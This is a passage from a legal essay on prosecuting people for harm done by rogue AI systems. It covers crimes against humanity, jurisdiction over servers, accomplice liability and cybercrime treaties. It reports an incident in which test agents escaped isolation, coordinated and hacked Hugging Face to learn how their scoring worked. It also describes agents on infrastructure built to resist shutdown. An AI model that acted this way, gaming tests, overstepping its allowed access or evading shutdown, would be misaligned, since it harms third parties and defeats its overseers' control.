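The main obstacle is the Rome Statute's requirement that the attack follow or further the policy of a state or organisation. This excludes unrelated acts and random acts by individuals on their own. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepts that a hacker group or a company could be such an organisation. The Canadian company might therefore qualify, but its policy was to sell software, and a system that nobody controls is not carrying out that policy.

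The company's position would be worse if its leaders learned that the system was killing people and chose to leave it running. Under the ICC's rules, a deliberate failure to act can count as a policy only in exceptional circumstances, when the aim is to encourage the attack. Leaders who were protecting their profits could reply that they had no such aim. A national court might be less strict, since it is unclear, according to Wilmshurst and colleagues, whether customary international law requires a policy at all. The prosecution would still have to prove that the accused knew about the attack and intended his own part in it.

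**Genocide** has the most demanding mental element. The accused must kill members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or commit one of four other listed acts against them, intending to destroy the group in whole or in part. According to the draft, cyber attacks on water, electricity, medical care or food production could be means of genocide. But the perpetrator must target the victims because they belong to the group. Bengio's example of a system that designs a virus to reduce the human population would probably not qualify, because humanity as a whole is not a protected group.

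Incitement to genocide is a separate offence, which a person can commit even if no genocide follows. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped to run a radio station, over its broadcasts calling for the extermination of the Tutsis. A rogue AI could flood social media with similar messages. But a court could convict somebody of incitement only if that person intended the destruction of the targeted group.

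Under the 1984 convention, **torture** must be intentional, and an official must at least acquiesce in it. The engineer in the invented case worked for a private company, so she could not be guilty of torture merely because patients suffered terribly. The charge is more plausible if a government uses the system. If an AI running a prison started keeping inmates awake for days to make them confess, a prison governor who found out and let it continue might have acquiesced in torture, although his lawyers would argue that no person had inflicted the pain intentionally.

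The ICC's remaining core crime, aggression, applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. Apart from piracy, all these crimes depend on a larger human undertaking, such as a war, a policy of attacking civilians, a plan to destroy a group or an official's abuse of power. A person could use AI to commit any of these crimes, but the further a system is from human control, the harder it is to connect the harm it does to such an undertaking.

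### Where a rogue AI is

Any state may seize pirates partly because they are outside every state's territory. A rogue AI on the internet is in a different position, because AI systems run on physical computers, and nearly all of those are in some country. If a server is on a ship, the flag state has jurisdiction over it, and if it is on a satellite, the state that registered the satellite does.

The prosecutor's draft applies ordinary territorial rules to remote attacks. If someone in one country launches a cyber operation during an armed conflict to kill patients in another country's hospital, the crime takes place in both countries. The draft compares this to firing a missile across the border. It also cites a 2024 lawsuit against Bahrain, in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that a person who manipulates a British computer from abroad is acting in Britain as well as abroad.

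An attack that uses cloud computing may take place in more than two countries at once. But the ICC Office of the Prosecutor does not expect to claim jurisdiction merely because data passed through a member state's cables or servers. A dormant copy of an AI system on a server is more than passing data, but it would still be a weak connection to the state where the server is if it had done nothing. Piracy happens on the high seas, where no state has territorial authority, whereas in the invented case Canada, Brazil and Kenya would all have a territorial claim to try the engineer.

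Some AI agents run on networks designed so that no single person or company can switch them off. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, describe three technologies that make this possible:

- Blockchains are shared records kept by many computers. They can run programs that even the person who launched them may be unable to change or stop.
- Secure hardware runs code in a sealed part of a computer's memory, so the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter it.
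- Decentralised hardware networks pay people in digital tokens to lend out equipment such as processors and storage drives.

An agent with its own cryptographic keys can hold money and pay for its own computing power. One program, Truth Terminal, asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a digital currency that was briefly worth $1 billion. On a platform called Spore.fun, agents can create new agents, and the people who deploy them cannot on their own shut them down.

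Hu and Rong call this "infrastructural sovereignty", but they note that the agents are still within reach of the law, because the cables and data centres underneath these networks are subject to national jurisdiction. Brazil can order the owner of a computer in Brazil to turn it off, but it cannot do the same in thirty other countries, where the agent may keep running. Decentralisation therefore makes the law harder to enforce, but it does not create a new high seas, outside every state's territory. It may also make prosecution harder, because someone who lends out a computer may not know what is running in its sealed memory.

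Declaring such a system an enemy of mankind would not entitle a government to disable the system's machines on another state's territory. The *Lotus* rule forbids enforcement there, even by a warship chasing pirates.

If Kenyan officials flew to Brazil and unplugged the servers without permission, they would clearly break this rule. Governments disagree about how it applies to remote operations that cause no physical damage, but their disagreement is not about whether the target is an enemy of mankind. Deleting software is less objectionable than killing an outlaw, but the servers have an owner, and other customers may depend on them, perhaps including another hospital.

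Kenya would have other options. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law arguably requires states that allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory to try to prevent harm to people both at home and abroad. If Brazil failed to do this, Kenya could demand that it act and might be entitled to impose countermeasures such as sanctions. In an extreme case, a state might also invoke self-defence. These rules govern relations between states and do not give a court jurisdiction over the engineer.

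### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

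Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. METR based its account on more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse them. METR warns that these tools were often unreliable.

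The incident is a borderline case of rogue AI. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together, but they were running in the company's own test, and much of their activity ended within days, when their runs stopped. The incident also does not fit any of the crimes discussed above, because a break-in at a technology company in peacetime is an ordinary cybercrime, even when AI agents carry it out.

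METR's findings raise a new question about crimes against humanity, which is whether a group of AI agents could count as an organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work, and the group developed its own rules for pausing or vetoing actions. An ICC trial chamber has held that a group can be an organisation if it has the resources, means and capacity to carry out an attack on civilians. A large group of AI agents might one day meet that description. If a court accepted this, a person who knowingly helped the group could be guilty even if no human had made the policy to attack. That would be a bold reading of the law, because it would treat agents that cannot be defendants as able to have a criminal policy.

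The authorities that responded to the break-in did not need universal jurisdiction. California, where OpenAI is based, sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the makers of general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI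 and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026).

California can act because the company is located there, and the Commission can act because the companies offer their models in the EU. Neither action is a criminal trial, but an American prosecutor could also rely on ordinary territorial jurisdiction if the evidence supported a charge.

### When ordinary links are not enough

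After a more harmful incident, many states would probably have a territorial claim, and the difficulty would be getting hold of the suspect. Canada or Kenya could ask Portugal to extradite the engineer if she were on holiday there, but the request might fail because there was no extradition treaty or because she was unlikely to get a fair trial. Universal jurisdiction would matter only if extradition failed and Portugal could not try her on behalf of the state that wanted her.

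Universal jurisdiction would not help if she stayed in a country that protected her, as a government might if it considered her company important to its economy or army. If she traveled and another country arrested her, the government protecting her could apply the kind of pressure that led Belgium and Spain to narrow their laws. Universal jurisdiction would therefore fill a real but small gap, and it would be least dependable against people with powerful protectors.

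### The four reasons applied to AI

The shared threat is the most promising reason for letting any state try people for harm done by a rogue AI. A system that copies itself across borders could harm almost any country. It may have private origins, is hard to police and can damage many countries at once, all features that Kontorovich thinks made piracy suitable for universal jurisdiction. But states have not agreed on how to define the crime or punish it.

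The argument from gravity depends on whether one judges the harm or what the accused did. A rogue AI could kill more people than many war criminals have. But an engineer who was careless about safeguards has not done something comparable to torture, even if the consequences are worse. The argument is much stronger against someone who released a system in order to kill people, because that act is comparable to torture.

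| Reason for universal jurisdiction | Does it apply to a rogue AI? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The act happens outside every state | Hardly ever | The servers and victims are normally on some state's territory, even if the network is decentralised |
| It threatens all states alike | Yes, if the system can spread and do serious damage in most countries | Courts have not accepted a shared threat as enough for drug trafficking |
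| It is exceptionally grave | Only if the harm is extreme and someone caused it deliberately or knowingly | In a hard AI crime, no person is guilty |
| The trying state acts as trustee for the international community | Only if the conduct already amounts to a core international crime | Customary international law has no separate crime of creating, hosting or helping a rogue AI |

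## Which operators, hosts and enablers could be held liable

The hypothetical case has so far had one main suspect, the engineer in Canada who switched off an AI system's safeguards. A real incident would probably involve more people. Suppose that after the system copies itself onto rented servers in Brazil, a volunteer in New Zealand keeps it running by restarting copies that crash and moving them when a machine fails. He can't tell the system what to do, but he knows that it is attacking hospitals in Kenya and that patients are dying. An exchange in Singapore converts the system's cryptocurrency into the dollars that pay its rent. The volunteer then goes on holiday to Portugal, where police arrest him. Portugal has no other link to him, the system or the victims.

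Portugal could rely on universal jurisdiction only if the harm amounted to a crime that any state may try, which is doubtful. If the system disabled hospitals across Kenya, and a court accepted that a person who deliberately caused the resulting deaths would be guilty of a crime against humanity, the court would still have to decide who had committed the crime or taken part in it.

Lawyers call the different ways of taking part in a crime modes of liability. Coco applies the modes of liability in international criminal law to AI, and distinguishes crimes committed with an AI system from crimes committed by one. The second kind may be hard AI crimes. The volunteer's case falls between the two, because he did not choose the target but knowingly kept the attack going.

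### What each person must have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless the rules for a particular crime set a different standard. A person intends a death if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read the second part as requiring near certainty.

The engineer's guilt therefore depends on what she wanted and what she knew. If she switched off the safeguards because she wanted the system to attack hospitals, she intended the deaths. Under Article 30, she also intended them if she did not want to hurt anyone but had seen the system take down every hospital network it reached in testing and knew it was about to reach real ones.

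Suppose the system attacked a hospital network in one test out of a hundred, and the engineer switched off the safeguards to meet a deadline even though she thought it might happen again. She was reckless, meaning that she knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. Recklessness generally does not satisfy the mental element that Article 30 requires. If she never ran the tests, she was only negligent, because she should have foreseen the danger but did not.

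Recklessness can be enough for some war crimes in other courts. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully. According to the Red Cross commentary on it, someone who accepts that a result is possible, without being certain of it, acts wilfully. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

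Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. Under the tribunal's standard, the general could be guilty as a perpetrator. The same reasoning might apply to a reckless engineer, but only if Kenya were at war and her actions were connected to the fighting.

Negligence is not enough for a core international crime, except under a special rule for military commanders. The Red Cross commentary expressly excludes ordinary negligence and lack of foresight, and Coco explains that the threshold is deliberately high. A person who never thought about hospitals has not chosen to harm anyone in them, so convicting her of one of the worst crimes in international law would misdescribe what she did. Coco suggests that lawmakers could lower the threshold for people who take too little care in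 designing or deploying AI. Meanwhile, Canada or Kenya could charge a negligent engineer with an ordinary offence such as manslaughter, but Portugal would have no jurisdiction over that offence.

It is unclear how well a person must understand the technology. One view is that users should know in detail how a system works and how it will behave in different settings. The other is that this asks too much, and courts should consider what effects the person expected in the particular setting. The second view is more workable, because the volunteer knows that hospitals fail when the system runs, even if he has no idea why it attacks them.

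### The engineer and her company

A direct perpetrator carries out the crime herself, even if from a distance. In one of Coco's examples, a government hacker secretly corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it misidentifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets, and the enemy's own weapons strike them. Coco thinks the hacker could be guilty as a direct perpetrator, much as if he had pulled a trigger. An engineer who released a system to disable hospitals could be guilty in the same way, and losing control of it afterwards would not excuse her.

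The Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. The textbook example is a doctor who hands a nurse a poisoned syringe and tells her it contains medicine. The nurse is an innocent agent, and several scholars would treat an AI system in the same way. Coco objects that an AI system is an actual instrument, not a person used as one. He would call the engineer a direct perpetrator, but accepts that this makes little difference because she is a perpetrator either way.

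The distinction matters more when an AI system uses people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents that hire workers through online platforms. On one platform, RentAHuman, an agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

Suppose the engineer told the system to have a courier plug a hard drive into a hospital computer in Nairobi. If the courier thought it was a routine delivery, the engineer committed the crime through him. If the system hired him without being told to, he is just as innocent, but no guilty person used him to commit the crime.

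People can also commit a crime jointly. ICC judges require a common plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime, and a contribution without which the plan would have failed. If an analyst hid the test results, the engineer switched off the safeguards and the chief executive approved the launch, all knowing that hospitals would fail, each could be guilty of the whole crime. But most companies plan to sell a product, and a plan to sell it too early is not virtually certain to lead to a crime against humanity.

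Some scholars therefore turn to a broader doctrine, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. Under this doctrine, people who join a criminal plan are also guilty of crimes outside the plan if those crimes were a natural and foreseeable result. It seems to suit AI systems that go beyond their instructions. For example, officials might use a system to drive a minority from its homes, and the system might start killing people. Coco is unpersuaded because someone must still commit the additional crime, and a machine cannot commit one. The Rome Statute does not include the doctrine, and its basis in customary law is disputed.

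The chief executive could be guilty of failing to control his staff. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, a superior is liable if he had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute makes this harder to prove against civilians, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. A military commander is liable even if he only should have known.

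Coco doubts that an AI system can be a subordinate, because it is a tool and cannot commit the crime that the superior has to prevent. On this view, the chief executive is answerable only for people. If he learned that the engineer had deliberately made the system attack hospitals, and he neither stopped her nor reported her, he could be guilty even though he could not control the system, because he still controlled her. But if she had only been careless, she would have committed no international crime for him to prevent or punish.

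### The server firm that ignores a warning

The owner of the Brazilian server firm has only rented out machines. Failing to act is a crime only if the law imposes a duty to act. Coco gives the example of a user who realises that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, has a duty to stop it and deliberately leaves it running. It is less clear whether a server owner has such a duty. A Brazilian court order to disconnect the machines would create one, but an email from a foreign government might not.

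The owner's knowledge can also change within a few days:

| Day | What the owner knows | Consequence under Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new customer has rented machines and paid | He has no guilty knowledge |
| 4 | An automated complaint, like hundreds he receives, reports suspicious traffic from one machine | He may be careless if he ignores it, but that is not enough |
| 7 | Kenya's government sends a message headed "patients dying", which he decides not to open | Many national courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but Article 30 has no express rule on it |
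| 8 | He reads the message, confirms that his machines are responsible and leaves them on | He knows that more patients will die in the ordinary course of events |

A prosecutor could try to avoid the question of duty by arguing that the owner is acting, rather than failing to act, because he supplies electricity and a network connection every hour and charges for them. This is a good argument from the eighth day onwards, although he might have reason to delay, since the warning could be a hoax and the same machines might hold another hospital's records. He could defend a day spent checking more easily than a month of charging for the service.

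### The volunteer and the exchange

If supplying the machines counts as an act, the owner would most naturally be an accomplice, as would the volunteer and the managers of the exchange. Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a crime, and international tribunals have generally required the help to have a substantial effect on the crime. The helper does not need to have an agreement with the perpetrator and can be far away, like the Somali negotiators whom American prosecutors charged with helping pirates from land.

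The volunteer's help had a substantial effect if the copies would have stopped without him. The exchange's effect is harder to judge, because the system might have found another exchange within an hour.

Courts disagree about what state of mind makes a helper liable. The Rome Statute requires him to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone interpreted customary law as requiring only that he know he is helping. Neither rule requires him to share the perpetrator's aim. A dealer who sells machetes for a genocide need not want to destroy the group himself, as long as he knows that his customers do.

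The volunteer may believe that AI systems have a right to exist, and regret what this one is doing. He knows he is prolonging the attack, but his purpose is to keep the system running. The exchange's managers may know what the money pays for, but their purpose is to earn a commission. If they do know, both they and the volunteer could meet the customary rule's mental requirement but not the ICC's. The volunteer would meet both if he hoped to see Kenya's hospitals fail.

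The Rome Statute has a separate rule for contributions to a crime by a "group of persons" acting with a common purpose. Under this rule, the helper need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco applies the rule to a technology supplier that maintains an AI system for a client it knows to be planning crimes. The rule does not suit the exchange, because its customer is a piece of software rather than a group of persons such as a gang.

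A Portuguese court would apply Portuguese law, so the outcome for the volunteer could depend on which country he visited. The same is true of anyone else who travels, although a minister who sheltered the exchange might have immunity.

### What the Lundin and Lafarge cases show

Two European cases test how far businesspeople are liable for distant crimes that benefited their companies. In November 2021 Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, who had represented companies in the Lundin Oil group, with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. The prosecutors allege that the Sudanese army and allied militias broke the laws of war while securing the area where the group was looking for oil, and that the two men helped bring about those operations.

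Lundin is a Swedish citizen, so Sweden can try him on the basis of his nationality. Schneiter is a Swiss citizen who lives in Switzerland, and the case against him rests on universal jurisdiction. He argued that international law does not allow such jurisdiction for crimes in a civil war, or when the suspect is abroad. The Supreme Court of Sweden (2022) rejected both arguments. Much like the *Lotus* court, it asked whether any international rule prohibited the trial, rather than whether one permitted it.

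The judges added that Swedish law requires some connection to Sweden even under universal jurisdiction. They found the connection sufficient in Schneiter's case because he had represented companies whose parent was Swedish and prosecutors had charged him together with a Swede. The volunteer would have no such ties to the country that arrested him. Under the Swedish approach, his presence there would count in favour of a trial, but a court might decide that a holiday visit is not enough on its own.

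Schneiter also argued that the prosecution relied on a Swedish idea of complicity with no basis in international law. The Supreme Court left that question for the trial, so the verdict could show whether a national court feels bound by the international tribunals' rules on helpers. The verdict was due on 3 December 2026, but the trial court has postponed it to 17 February 2027 because the judges are still writing it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E Samuelson, a defence lawyer, considers anything other than a complete acquittal unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

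The French case concerns Lafarge, a cement maker that kept a factory open in northern Syria during the civil war. Its Syrian subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State, so that staff and lorries could get through. France did not need universal jurisdiction because Lafarge is a French company.

A Paris appeals court dropped the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity in 2019. It reasoned that Lafarge had paid to keep the factory running, not to associate itself with Islamic State's crimes. The *Decision* (2021) of the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned that ruling. It held that an accomplice is liable if he knows the perpetrators are committing or will commit a crime against humanity and his help makes it easier. He need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. A wish to make money is a motive and does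 not affect intent.

The judges thought a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, even though their combined acts make such crimes possible. Cossart, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), who represent the organisations that brought the complaint, welcome the ruling in *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* as removing an obstacle to holding companies liable. The ruling decided only that there was enough evidence to investigate Lafarge as a suspect, and that investigation is still open.

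Lafarge's first French conviction was for other offences, financing terrorism and breaking sanctions. A Paris court convicted it on 13 April 2026 for paying nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups in 2013 and 2014. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, five. The court fined the company €1.125 million for the financing, the maximum. The defence said that the groups had extorted the money, but the judges answered that Lafarge could have closed the factory. All the defendants appealed on 28 April, according to *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), an analysis by the French business law firm Gide.

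If other courts follow the French reasoning, the exchange's managers could not defend themselves by saying that they only wanted their commission. The case also shows how prosecutors can prove knowledge. In September 2013, Lafarge's security committee recorded in the minutes of its weekly calls that it was becoming harder to operate without negotiating, directly or indirectly, with groups that the United States and international bodies classed as terrorists. An exchange's internal alerts about a suspicious customer could be equally damaging evidence.

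### When no person committed the main crime

In both company cases, prosecutors could point to armed men who had allegedly committed the main crimes. The volunteer's lawyers would argue that he helped no such person. An accomplice is guilty only if somebody else commits or attempts the crime, and Coco concludes that no such crime exists if a fully autonomous system did everything. The volunteer could therefore know every detail of the attack and still not be an accomplice. Portugal's criminal code raises the same difficulty because it defines an accomplice as someone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional act.

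The simplest solution is to identify a human perpetrator. If the engineer deliberately used the system to attack the hospitals, she is the perpetrator, and anyone who knowingly keeps her attack going is helping her. The volunteer may never have heard of her, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that a helper be aware of the essential elements of the perpetrator's crime. He might still argue that he thought the system was acting on its own. If the engineer was merely reckless or careless, there may be no perpetrator for him to have helped.

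A second solution is to treat the volunteer as the perpetrator. A person who supplies a murderer with a gun is normally only an accomplice, because the murderer then decides for himself to shoot. After the volunteer helps, no other person makes such a decision. He is more like a man who keeps refuelling a driverless lorry while it runs people over. Most people would say that he is killing them, even if someone else built the lorry.

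This approach helps a prosecutor at the ICC, where an accomplice must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, but a perpetrator only has to be aware that the deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. A volunteer who regrets the deaths could therefore escape conviction as an accomplice and still be guilty as a perpetrator. If he is the perpetrator, anyone who knowingly helps him, such as the exchange or the server owner, is assisting a human perpetrator.

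No court has decided such a case. The argument is strongest if the system would stop without the volunteer. If a thousand other copies are running, the defence can say that the same patients would have died anyway. He also has little control over the crime, since he can prolong the attack but cannot direct it. The argument is weaker still against the exchange, which only processes payments. Even against the volunteer, the prosecution would have to connect his conduct to a wider attack and, if the court required it, show that an organisation's policy was behind that attack.

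A group of volunteers might supply that connection. Suppose fifty people on a forum agree to keep the system running so that it can go on attacking Kenya. They are a group with a common criminal purpose, and each could be liable for his contribution. A member who urged others to join could be guilty of instigation if his words influenced them. But if the members only want to save a system they admire, keeping it running is not in itself a criminal purpose, even if they know about the deaths. The prosecution would then have to go back to arguing that individual members were perpetrators.

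Krook explains that under English law, a court can convict an accessory without convicting the person who carried out the act. But the rule still depends on a person having carried it out. The doctrine of the innocent agent has the same problem, unless a court is willing to treat a machine as an innocent agent.

A court could also treat the AI system as a person for this purpose alone, so that the volunteer had a perpetrator to help. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more cautious legal fiction that does not make the system a person. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict events for foresight, and its safety features for care. A court would then map how people, companies and AI systems had influenced one another and divide the blame among the humans.

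The approach is more promising for civil cases, the main focus of their examples, than for this one. A system's safety features can be evidence of what its developer did to prevent harm, but not of what a volunteer in New Zealand knew. The Rome Statute also requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A judge who invented a perpetrator to convict an accomplice would probably break that rule.

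The Lafarge verdict suggests that an offence that does not depend on a later crime would be a better solution. According to Gide, the Paris court held that financing terrorism is complete once a person pays money intended for a terrorist act, even if the act never takes place and the payer does not want the money used that way. The prosecution still had to prove that the defendants knew what kind of groups they were paying, so Gide exaggerates when it complains that this reduces the mental element to nothing. But the offence does cover people whose money never paid for an attack.

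An offence of knowingly paying for or hosting a dangerous AI system could work the same way. The prosecution would prove what the exchange knew about the system when it made the payment, and the court would not need to decide whether software can commit murder. Existing terrorist-financing laws would rarely apply, because they require a link to terrorism and a rogue AI may have no political aim or human organisation behind it. Parliaments would have to create the new offence, and it would not automatically fall under universal jurisdiction.

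### Strict liability and agent identifiers

Strict liability would remove the need to prove a guilty mind. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Christine Carpenter to apply it to AI attacks that are "ultrahazardous". Carpenter would consider how great the risk is, whether reasonable care could eliminate it and how unusual the activity is. Coco accepts that this would depart significantly from international criminal law, but thinks it may be necessary if the evidence needed to prove intent cannot be obtained.

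Krook would divide strict liability by role. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and deliberately bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence requiring intent. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. He wants to ensure that someone is responsible even for a hard AI crime.

The case for strict liability is strongest against the Canadian company. It chose to build the system, it profits from it, and it can buy insurance. A large fine or an order to compensate the Kenyan families would give it a reason to be careful even if nobody could prove what its engineers foresaw. Strict liability would be much harsher on the Brazilian server firm, which would be guilty from the moment the first copy arrived. To protect itself, it might have to inspect everything its customers ran.

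Strict liability is also a poor fit for universal jurisdiction. Other countries tolerate a trial in Portugal because the accused has done something that everyone recognises as a grave wrong. They would be less likely to accept the trial of an engineer who had taken every precaution. Prosecutors don't need strict liability against the volunteer, since he knew what he was doing. Strict liability would mainly add defendants like the engineer, whom a country with no link to the events has the least reason to try.

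Other proposals would make it easier to find out which AI system did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann et al., 2024) considers giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and keeping logs of their activity. In the hypothetical case, an identifier could link each copy to the company that built it and let Kenya tell the server owner which copy was attacking its hospitals. Logs could show when the volunteer restarted it.

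This would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents there were running in a company's own test. An escaped system might remove its identifier, or the volunteer might remove it.

Identifiers would be more useful if server firms refused to run agents without them. A firm's owner who accepted an unmarked agent would then be breaking a clear rule, and a Brazilian regulator could fine him. To convict him of an international crime, a prosecutor would still have to prove that he knew what the agent was doing.

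## How a new crime could be added: cybercrime and the proposals for AI

Lawyers have been proposing universal jurisdiction over hackers for almost twenty years. Governments could have created it when they negotiated two cybercrime treaties, but they agreed on other rules. Those rules are the best guide to how governments would treat a similar proposal for AI.

### Hackers as pirates

Rho (2007), in *Blackbeards of the Twenty-First Century*, described cyberspace as the modern high seas and asked whether foreigners could sue hackers under the Alien Tort Statute, the law used in the *Filártiga* case. In 2004 the US Supreme Court had limited such suits to offences that international law defines about as specifically as it defined piracy in the eighteenth century. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer looked for agreement both that the conduct is wrong and that any nation that finds the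 offender may prosecute him. Rho concluded that some computer attacks might qualify, but that cybercrime as a whole did not yet.

In a 2010 article on cyberterrorism, the legal scholar Kelly Gable argued for criminal trials. She traced the danger to the internet's basic protocols, which let an intruder use one computer to reach others. She doubted that anyone would fix this soon, so she thought deterrence was the best alternative and universal jurisdiction the most feasible way to prosecute.

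Parker, in *Piracy on the Internet High Seas*, extends the proposal from terrorists to hackers in general. His definition covers any crime committed by penetrating or damaging a computer system through another system or device. He argues that all countries share cyberspace, as they share the sea, and that none can easily close it off. He admits that hacking is probably not wicked enough to rank with Nazi crimes, so he relies instead on Luban's theory that the pirate's real offence was to insult state authority. A hacker who reaches into a country, does damage and vanishes shows that its government cannot protect its people.

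Parker also argues that the ordinary grounds of jurisdiction fail online. If a harmful effect is enough to give a country jurisdiction, anyone who posts a web page may be subject to the law of every country where people can read it. Other grounds are too narrow. When attackers halted trading on the New Zealand stock exchange in August 2020 by flooding it with traffic, New Zealand could not rely on its right to protect the state, because the exchange was not a state body. But New Zealand did not need that ground, since the harm occurred on its territory. And if the problem is that too many countries can claim the same case, universal jurisdiction would make it worse.

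Parker's main example is the Lovebug virus of May 2000, which spread through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and stole passwords. It infected computers in the British Parliament and the US government and caused about $10 billion in damage. Investigators traced it to a student in the Philippines, which had no law against what he had done. The country passed one within weeks, too late to apply to him. Parker thinks other countries could have sought justice if they had had a basis for jurisdiction other than territory.

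The case does not support this conclusion. The United States already had jurisdiction, because it had a law against computer damage and had suffered the harm at home. It could not extradite the suspect because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the Philippines had no law against hacking. Universal jurisdiction would not have filled that gap, but a treaty can oblige a country to pass such a law.

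Parker is more persuasive about safe havens. In 2021 hackers shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, and demanded a ransom. The company's chief executive said they were in Russia. Parker argues that they would not dare to leave Russia if any state could try them. An American arrest warrant already has much of this effect in countries that extradite to the United States, so universal jurisdiction would extend it only to countries that do not extradite there but would try the hackers themselves.

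Abdelkarim (2023), an Egyptian judge, suggests a different foundation for universal jurisdiction over cyber-terrorism. *Employing the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) to Impose Universal Jurisdiction Regarding Cyber-Terrorism* relies on a doctrine that governments endorsed in 2005, under which each state must protect its people from mass atrocities and other states may step in if it fails. But the doctrine gives national courts no new power over foreigners. Governments limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they placed any use of force under the UN Security Council.

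### What governments agreed instead

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe completed in 2001, requires its parties to criminalise a list of computer offences, including unauthorised access and interference with data or systems. The Lovebug case showed the need for such laws. *Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) reports that the convention had 78 parties by February 2025, including the United States and nearly every European country.

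Russia wanted a broader treaty under the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. More than sixty states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Others can sign until the end of 2026. The convention takes effect only after forty states have ratified it.

Both treaties deal with jurisdiction in Article 22.

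| Situation | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| The offence takes place on the state's territory | The state must have jurisdiction | The state must have jurisdiction |
| It takes place on the state's ships or aircraft | Must, unless the state opts out | Must |
| A national of the state commits it | Must, if the act is also a crime where it took place or took place outside every state; the state may opt out | May; this also covers stateless people who live there |
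| The victim is a national of the state | Not mentioned | May |
| The victim is the state itself | Not mentioned | May |
| Someone abroad takes part in a plan to launder the proceeds in the state | Not mentioned | May |
| The suspect is present, and the state refuses to extradite him because he is its own national | Must | Must |
| The suspect is present, and the state does not extradite him for some other reason | Not mentioned | May |
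| National law provides some other ground | Not excluded | Not excluded, subject to general international law |

The last two rows matter most for universal jurisdiction. The hijacking convention requires a state to prosecute any suspect it finds and does not extradite, while the cybercrime treaties require this only for the state's own nationals. The UN convention allows a state to prosecute foreigners in the same situation but does not require it to.

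Even so, the option could help in the hypothetical case. Suppose Portugal, Canada and Kenya had all joined the UN convention, and Portugal's parliament had adopted the optional ground. If Portugal refused to extradite the engineer because she might not get a fair trial, its own courts could try her. Prosecutors would have to prove that she had meant the system to interfere with the hospitals' computers, because the offences require intent. The charge would be for disabling computers, not for the patients' deaths. But prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime against humanity.

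Governments rejected stronger jurisdiction rules. Scher-Zagier describes an Egyptian proposal for essentially universal jurisdiction over offences that involved an organised criminal group and had serious consequences in another country. Russia's draft would have obliged a state to extradite or prosecute a suspect whenever the treaty allowed another state to claim jurisdiction, including when the offence harmed a company with an office in that other state. Other governments showed little interest. In terms of Breyer's test, they agreed that hacking is wrong but not that every state must be ready to try any hacker it finds.

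### Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality

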